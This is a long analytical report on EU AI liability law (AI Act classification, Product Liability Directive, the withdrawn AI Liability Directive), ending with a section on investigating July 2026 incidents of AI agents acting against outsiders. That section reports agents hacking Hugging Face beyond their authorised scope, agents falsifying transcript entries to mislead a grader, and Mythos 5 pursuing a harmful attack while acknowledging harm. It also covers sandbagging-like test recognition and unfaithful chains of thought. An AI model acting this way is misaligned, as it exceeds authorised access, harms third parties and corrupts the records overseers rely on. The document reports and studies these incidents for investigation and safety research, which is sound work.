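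This is a generous reading of "direct". Under it, the Act would not require anyone to record what the forecast was or which data it used, though investigators may need to know both after a blackout.

### A grid anomaly detector

Anomaly detectors look for unusual patterns in data from the grid. Three of the European Commission's examples describe very similar software.

| What the detector does | Classification |
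|---|---|
| Finds anomalies during grid operation to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Finds anomalies for a human operator to check, or as a basis for future improvements | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can take precautions | Not high-risk |

All three detectors inform people who then decide what to do, so the presence of a human can't explain the difference. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also notes a general principle in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

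Timing explains part of it. If engineers consult a detector once a month to plan improvements, it is unlikely to cause an accident by missing something. But the outage warning also concerns live operation, and switching loads to prevent an outage looks very much like a decision about load distribution or stability.

The Commission excludes the outage warning mainly because it is only one of several precautions and is not essential for safe operation. This suggests a workable distinction in which a detector would be high-risk if operators depend on it for urgent decisions about critical functions, but not if other safeguards would catch what it misses. However, the draft applies this distinction inconsistently, since it classifies software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk while describing it as an additional safety component that nobody needs in order to manage the bridge.

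The draft also points out that a false warning does not itself create an outage. A missed warning is more dangerous because it may lead an operator to believe that nothing is wrong. The Commission bases its classification in the bridge example on this danger. Its chapter on products also counts false negatives as failures.

The same detector could therefore be high-risk for one operator and not for another. The provider's description of its intended purpose will often decide whether it is high-risk. However, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes them in its examples or sales material. A provider that advertises its detector for preventing blackouts would therefore be wise to build in proper logs.

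### A controller that switches lines by itself

The draft has no example of a controller that changes grid connections without human approval. The closest comparison is AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, which the European Commission treats as high-risk. The Commission excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. By the same reasoning, a controller that opens switches to prevent overloads would probably be high-risk, while a tool that recommends switching actions the evening before probably would not.

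The provider could argue against this by describing the controller as a cheaper alternative to redispatch, and so as a way to optimise performance. That argument would fail under Article 6(1b) if a wrong switch could endanger people, for example by cutting off a hospital. The provider could also point out that separate devices protect overloaded lines by disconnecting them, but those devices can't restore power to a town that the controller has disconnected.

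A harder objection is based on recital 55, part of the introduction to the Act, which describes safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A controller that manages the grid every day might not meet this description, because the grid depends on it to function. But under this reading, an operator could escape the duties by making its grid more dependent on AI, which would be absurd. Recitals are not binding, and the traffic light example suggests that the Commission does not read this one so strictly.

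### An energy-saving factory controller

A factory that makes compressed air for its own tools is not part of the public supply of electricity, gas or heating, so Annex III would not normally cover its controller. Annex I might, because it lists laws on machinery and pressure equipment.

If the air tank has a mechanical relief valve that works without the AI, a controller failure causes the tools to lose pressure or the factory to waste electricity, and Article 6(1a) excludes the controller. If the controller were the only protection against a burst tank, its failure would endanger people and Article 6(1b) would apply. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system with a safety function that is intended to predict runaway pressure and trigger a shutdown.

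The butadiene plant in Yokkaichi would be a harder case if it were in the EU. Its AI saves steam, but the column contains a flammable gas. The alarms, interlocks and fixed limits support the argument that a failure of the AI alone would not endanger anyone. Before relying on that argument, the supplier should test whether the interlocks still work when the AI gives the worst possible commands.

A controller that is a safety component is high-risk only if a third party must assess its product. If that product is machinery, the controller's logging duties will come from the Machinery Regulation.

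### Draft guidelines and unfinished standards

The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by February 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission released the draft on 19 May, extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were still a draft at the beginning of December. The chapter on products quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment, so the final version will have to update at least that definition. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation.

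Technical standards are also late. They matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

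The draft logging standard is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May. It has sections on events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help deployers monitor a system. The sample entry's inputs, version number and record of human intervention would fit under these headings. The draft also provides for continually reassessing which events to log. This would suit a controller whose weaknesses become apparent only in use.

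The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for more general logging requirements. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June, but that neither standard was finished. CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate parts on transparency and human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on the human oversight part until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

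Much of what the Act leaves open, including how detailed a log must be, will depend on these documents. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Arguments over the narrower scope

The EU's lawmakers justified the new definition by arguing that the old one was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Besides keeping logs, a provider of a high-risk system needs risk management, quality management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Imposing all of this on a demand forecaster would be expensive, would probably prevent few accidents, and might discourage companies from installing energy-saving software.

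Overlapping laws were another concern. A machine manufacturer would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* calls "double regulation". BISI, a British research institute, also cites a European Investment Bank finding that 62% of EU firms see fragmented rules and compliance burdens as major obstacles. That figure covers regulation in general, so it doesn't measure what the AI Act itself would have cost. ERTICO, an organisation for the transport technology sector, considers the amended rules more proportionate.

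There is a strong case for excluding harmless optimisers, but providers initially decide whether their own systems are harmless. A provider that claims one of the Act's exceptions for low-risk systems in Annex III must document its assessment and register the system. If it instead concludes that its forecaster is not a safety component, it apparently has to do neither, so authorities may learn about the system only after something has gone wrong.

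Article 6(1b) also concerns failure and malfunction, but an optimiser can increase danger while working as designed. If a controller saves energy by running closer to the pressure limit, as in the earlier example, the supplier could argue that nothing has malfunctioned. The Commission's draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, which would support a broader reading, but a failure must still cause that increase.

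Volkova and colleagues argued before the amendment that the definition is too narrow for grid control, and the draft's treatment of imbalance forecasts supports their criticism.

The strictest duties could reasonably remain limited to systems that can directly hurt people. But the Act could have required a wider group of industrial systems to keep a simple record of inputs, actions and versions, without requiring a conformity assessment for each. Basic logging costs little, and investigators can't recreate a missing log afterwards. As it stands, a grid operator or factory that wants such a record from an excluded system has to require it in the contract. Injured people have no such contract and depend on what they can obtain under liability law.

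## The EU Product Liability Directive: proving a defect that no one can explain

Since 1985, EU law has let an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product, and few claimants could have proved a defect in a neural network.

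The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and deals with both problems. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business.

The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old law continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

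### Products that keep learning

Article 7 defines a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

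Under recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is contrary to Matthias's argument that nobody could fairly be liable for a machine that rewrites its own rules.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer of a heating controller that was safe when sold but learned to behave dangerously two years later can therefore still be liable.

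The position is less clear for a controller that learns without a connection to its maker. The maker could argue that the dangerous behaviour appeared after the controller left the maker's control. The claimant could reply that the defect was the controller's ability to learn such behaviour, which it had from the start. The claimant's argument fits recital 32 better, but no court has ruled on the question.

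Learning can also turn a product into a legally new one. This happens if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but such a change restarts the ten years. It could also arguably bring a controller sold in 2025 under the new rules. To decide whether this has happened, a court would have to compare the controller's behaviour before and after the change, which is difficult if nobody saved the earlier version.

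### Disclosure under Article 9

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can in turn demand evidence from her that it needs for its defence.

Trade secrets do not entitle a manufacturer to refuse disclosure outright. The court can limit who sees a document, hold part of the hearing in private or give the claimant a redacted copy. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost is proportionate. A manufacturer that hands over 53,000 rows of unlabelled sensor readings could therefore have to label them and identify those from the relevant night.

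Recital 42 also counts as evidence documents that the manufacturer has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft law lets courts order such documents, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented. Under either approach, the manufacturer cannot recover a reading that the controller never stored.

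The directive also does not require an explanation of the network. A court can order the manufacturer to make its records understandable, but this is much easier than making a million weights understandable.

### Presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant still has the burden of proof, but Article 10 lightens it with several presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
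| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, or its causal role, is likely | Defect, causation or both |

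The presumption of defect for non-disclosure would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, who spent years seeking data that Tesla had all along. Even with the presumption, a claimant may still have to convince the court that the undisclosed data exists.

The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the AI cause it, which would require her to understand the network.

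The claimant must still show that a defect is likely. The directive does not say how probable "likely" is, but it must mean less than the "high degree of probability" that many national courts usually demand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty. Their version may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

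The manufacturer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It can also dispute that the case is excessively difficult to prove, for example by showing that replaying the saved controller would resolve the question in an afternoon.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the fact that its own engineers had never heard of the relevant test.

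Opacity alone is weak support for this defence, because people discover most faults in learned systems by running them. If a few hundred simulated nights would have revealed the dangerous behaviour, someone could have discovered the defect without understanding the network's weights. The defence is more plausible for a failure that depends on a rare combination of inputs, because no test programme can cover every combination. Better interpretability tools would narrow the defence further by giving makers another way to find such failures.

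This defence is in some tension with recital 32. If a maker is liable for unexpected behaviour because it designed a product that could behave that way, a court could find that the defect is the missing limit on that behaviour, and anyone could have discovered that the limit was missing.

Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may introduce new exclusions for specific types of product. Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law does not include it, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a defect nobody could have found.

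### A heating controller with complete logs

Suppose that in January 2027 a company sells a learned controller that decides when an electric heater should warm a home's hot-water tank. The company can update the controller over the internet. Another company made the tank and its temperature sensor. In November 2028 the water comes out of the shower at 78°C instead of the usual 60°C and badly burns the owner's arm.

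The controller may have chosen 78°C, the sensor may have given a false reading, the installer may have removed a temperature limit, or the owner may have changed the setting herself.

The controller kept complete logs, and the court orders the company to present them in readable form:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Electricity price unusually low; tank at 58°C |
| 02:00 | Controller sets target to 78°C |
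| 02:00 | Upper limit 80°C, the factory setting |
| 04:10 | Tank at 78°C; heating stops |
| Previous 30 days | No manual changes |

The entries rule out the installer and the owner, and the final reading matches the temperature of the water that burned her. The controller had apparently learned to store cheap electricity as very hot water. She can argue that people are entitled to expect a home heating system not to do this, and she needs no presumption to prove the defect. Overheated water typically causes burns, so the court presumes that the defect caused hers.

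Nobody has explained why the network preferred 78°C to 65°C, but the owner does not have to explain it. To rely on the development risk defence, the company has to prove that nobody could have discovered the behaviour. That would be hard, because a simulation of a few very cheap nights might have revealed it.

Complete logs could also have cleared it, for example by showing that the reading was stuck at 55°C while the water kept getting hotter. The owner would then have a strong claim against the maker of the tank and sensor. She could still argue that a safe controller should cope with a stuck sensor, since Article 7 covers the foreseeable effects of other products. But she would have to prove that failing to do so made the controller defective.

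### The same claim without logs

If the controller stored nothing, the company has no logs to disclose, so the presumption for non-disclosure doesn't apply. The result then depends on whether the law required logs.

If EU or national law required the controller to have the means to record its operation, the owner is in a good position. Under Recital 46, a product without those means breaks a mandatory safety rule, and the court should presume that it is defective. But the law would probably not require them in a controller sold in January 2027, because it would go on the market before the AI Act's logging rules apply.

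Without a logging duty, the owner could argue that water at 78°C is an obvious malfunction. Some product clearly malfunctioned, but to use this presumption against the controller's maker, she has to show that it was the controller, which she might have learned from the missing logs.

She could instead rely on excessive difficulty. Suppose her expert examines the equipment and estimates the chance that each suspect was responsible:

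| Possible cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| Controller's decision | 40% |
| False sensor reading | 30% |
| Installer's settings | 20% |
| Owner's settings | 10% |

If the court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, she loses against the controller's maker, even though the controller is the most probable cause. She would win if one company had sold the controller, tank and sensor as a single product, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it integrates. The first two causes would then both count against that company, for a total of 70%.

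She might improve her chances with evidence from other homes. Ten similar burns in homes with the same controller would make it more likely that hers was defective. Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective, but controllers that learn separately in each home may no longer be alike.

If she does reach the threshold, the missing logs disadvantage the company rather than her. The company has to rebut the presumption, and it has no record to show that its controller commanded only 60°C.

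### Incentives to keep records

Whether logs save a manufacturer money depends on how often claimants would win without them. Suppose N people bring claims for an average of A euros each. The controller was actually responsible in a share p of the cases, and claimants would win a share q without logs. If logs always reveal the true cause, the manufacturer saves

N · A · (q − p) − cost of logging

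With 100 claims of €20,000 each, p at 30% and q at 50%, logs save the manufacturer €400,000 before the cost of keeping them. If q is only 10%, logs cost the manufacturer €400,000 more in compensation, because 20 more people can prove valid claims. A manufacturer that trusts its controller therefore has a reason to keep logs, while one that suspects its controller is bad may prefer to keep none. The calculation leaves out the injuries that a manufacturer could prevent by studying its logs and any inference that a national court might draw from their absence.

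Companies expect to keep more records. Reed Smith advises manufacturers to review how long they retain documents and how quickly they could collect and explain them. The German chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK) complain in their *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that firms will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence, and they want stronger protection for trade secrets. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimates that the disclosure rules will cost only about €26,000 a year for companies and €35,000 for the courts. Both could be right if most of the expense comes from preparing for lawsuits that are never filed.

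Differing time limits weaken the incentive. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A maker that deleted its logs after six months would still have equipped the product to record them, so the presumption for missing logging equipment would probably not apply.

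A manufacturer benefits less from ignorance under this directive than under a law based on fault. It is liable whether or not it knew of the defect, and the development risk defence does not depend on what it actually knew. But not investigating still leaves less evidence for the owner to request. If the manufacturer's engineers analyse the network and record in a memo that it overheats the tank on cheap nights, the owner can ask for the memo. The directive reduces the legal risk of fixing such a problem, since a court may not find the old version defective merely because the company later released a better one.

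If a company can explain convincingly how its controller reached 78°C, proof may no longer be excessively difficult, and the owner would then lose the presumption that depends on that difficulty. This gives makers a reason to build systems that people can understand, but also to produce a SHAP chart that merely looks convincing. A court should therefore ask for the saved controller as well as the chart, so that an expert can check the chart against the controller.

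### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has compensated one can take over that person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. It excludes damage to the defective product and to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers damage to a laptop used for both work and films but not to a factory's compressor.

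Most of the losses an industrial controller is likely to cause therefore fall outside the directive. If an optimiser wears out a chiller, spoils a batch of rubber or wastes steam for a year, the factory has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law. A worker injured by the same controller can use the directive, even if the factory built the controller itself, because the definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make products for their own use.

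The directive does not allow claims for pure economic loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy either. Someone denied a mortgage because of a faulty credit model would need another law to recover anything, even if the denial did her more financial harm than a burned arm would.

If the water tank in the earlier example had flooded a shop instead of a flat, the directive would not cover the damaged stock, because it belongs to a business. The shopkeeper would also have no contract with the controller's developer, so she would generally have to prove negligence, including the causal link, which is difficult to prove when the controller is opaque.

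### National laws in December 2026

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must do so too. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

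Germany has since finished transposing the directive. The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament.

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will have to rely on existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. A homeowner in Salzburg could therefore find it harder to obtain the controller's logs than one across the border in Bavaria.

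It will take years to learn how courts apply words such as "likely" and "excessive". Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts have yet to rule on even the basic question of when a software fault justifies compensation. EU countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts, which should make it easier to see where those courts disagree.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

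In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Businesses could have used it as well as individuals, and against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output if three conditions were met:

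1. The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

The presumption would have applied to AI outside the high-risk category only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. It would not have applied to high-risk AI if the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption in either case.

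Suppose the developer in the shopkeeper's case had negligently failed to train and test its controller with faulty sensors. To prove that this caused the flood, the shopkeeper might have to train a second controller properly and see whether it stopped the pump. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove the negligence and that running the pump caused the flood, but the court could have presumed that the negligence caused the controller to run the pump.

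The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The dispute resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before the debate that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

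On the other side, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari accused Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones, and said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but withdrew it because national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some aspects of liability.

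From 9 December, the law that covers phone chargers also covers AI software, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei's objection, because a rulebook that is only partly in force and provides no compensation is of little use to the shopkeeper. Síkela's point about governments is harder to answer. Supporters of a new law would also have to explain why claimants should again have to prove fault, when the negligence may be as hard to find as the defect.

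Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI too. The product liability rules leave a gap here, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose AI system damages someone's computer during internal tests may have done neither. If the computer belongs to a company, the directive would not cover the damage anyway.

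## Investigating AI agents after the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents under test acted against outsiders in two incidents. Agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. The second incident caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

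An agent of this kind is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands and act on the results for hours or days. Its transcript records the commands, the results and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Investigators of the Tempe crash had no such written reasoning to use as evidence, but investigators of an agent have to check whether its reasoning is true.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

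OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

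OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete they were, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the senders' transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI then ran a broader search and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent. A court could demand the same check from any company that hands over a selection of its logs.

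METR learned only from the larger set of transcripts that agents had falsified some of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries in which the recorded command or result is false. The agents wrote that they wanted to mislead an automated grader that would read the transcripts, though OpenAI used no such grader. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Storing a log where an agent can't edit it therefore doesn't make the log reliable if the agent can falsify entries before they are stored.

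Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In its analysis, the model overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described one plainly deceptive act too charitably. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

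Anthropic also had trouble finding every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of 141,000 transcripts found three other cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The company found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts.

OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover its safeguards or planned remedies. It could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB, by contrast, has legal powers to demand evidence without an invitation.

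### How METR inferred motive

METR had its AI analyst label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
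| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst classed the grading program as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The evidence that agents had recognized the limits of their task is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many of the tasks were indeed impossible. METR found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

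These passages show that the limits appeared in the agents' reasoning, but they don't explain why the limits had so little effect. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. METR could not investigate this because training was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

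METR also could not run the main model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This preserves the evidence, but nobody can test a theory about why the model acted as it did until someone unlocks it.

### Chain-of-thought text as evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network calculates a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Developers train models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting.

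A chain of thought is part of the calculation, because the network takes it as input at every step. But each step also involves internal calculations that never appear in the text, so a chain of thought can leave out the reason for an action or include a reason that had no effect on it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. They also trained a model in six environments, each with a flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit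 the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments its chain of thought mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, because doing so takes no step-by-step reasoning. When METR researchers repeated the experiment later in 2025 with clues that took several steps to decode, models that used the clues almost always wrote about them.

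The transcripts are much better evidence of the agents' plans than of their motives. The agents could hardly have coordinated an attack over several days without writing the plan down, but they could have acted on a motive without mentioning it. If the labels are right, the figure of 97 agents out of 100 therefore reliably shows only what the agents wrote about.

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on its chains of thought. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid such training. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but not of their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat more credible.

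### Replaying the UK test with altered facts

AISI still had access to the model from its incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Mythos 5 had described the person it targeted as a persona in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, better information should have prevented it.

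Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI as follows:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack. Models use such summaries when a transcript becomes too long to read at once.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test.
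3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access, where another AI invented the results of its commands.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and was within the scope of the test.

After about four additions to the summary, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

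A replay resembles the but-for test, except that a language model may act differently each time, so the investigator has to compare rates:

effect = share of runs with the attack after the change − share before it

The prohibition lowered the attack rate from 100% to 12%, though with only 25 runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The 16 pieces of information changed the model's answers but had no measurable effect on the attack. The prohibition therefore had a far larger effect than evidence of harm, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about who the target was.

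It does not entirely rule out a mistake. During the task, the model sometimes wrote that the person was simulated even when the summary contradicted this, so it may have reached one conclusion while working and another when questioned. The team also averaged over random selections of the additions, which shows the effect of more evidence but not the effect of any single fact.

Other models showed the same discrepancy as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the person was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three models.

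### The case for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its arguments tended towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. In one, the model inferred that the person was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. That would be evidence only if

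P(instructions | simulated person) > P(instructions | real person)

and real programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the view that the person was simulated, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the person was real, so a model arguing for the true answer had valid arguments available and little need for invalid ones. A better test would include cases where the person really was simulated, or where concluding that the person was simulated would require the model to stop.

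Many attacking runs contained no reasoning about harm. The share that contained some ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. The team could not trace these patterns to their source because it lacked information about how the companies had trained the models.

### Models that identify a test

The team also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none.

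The newer Anthropic models' large apparent improvement may mean that they behave better, or only that they are better at identifying tests. They wrote that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

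The choice of scenario also affects the results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80% for an earlier model. The two studies counted different things, but a court that saw only the 0.3% figure would get a very different impression of the model from one that saw only the 30% figure.

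Another problem with simulation is that a model may detect it. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. AISI excluded the model from the replay experiment because its behaviour there might have revealed little about what it would do on a real network.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Replays show which changes alter a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts of the network that produce that behaviour. It examines the steps between input and output, whereas feature attribution scores the inputs.

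**Finding features.** At each layer, the network's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, x. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite x as a longer list f that is mostly zeros:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

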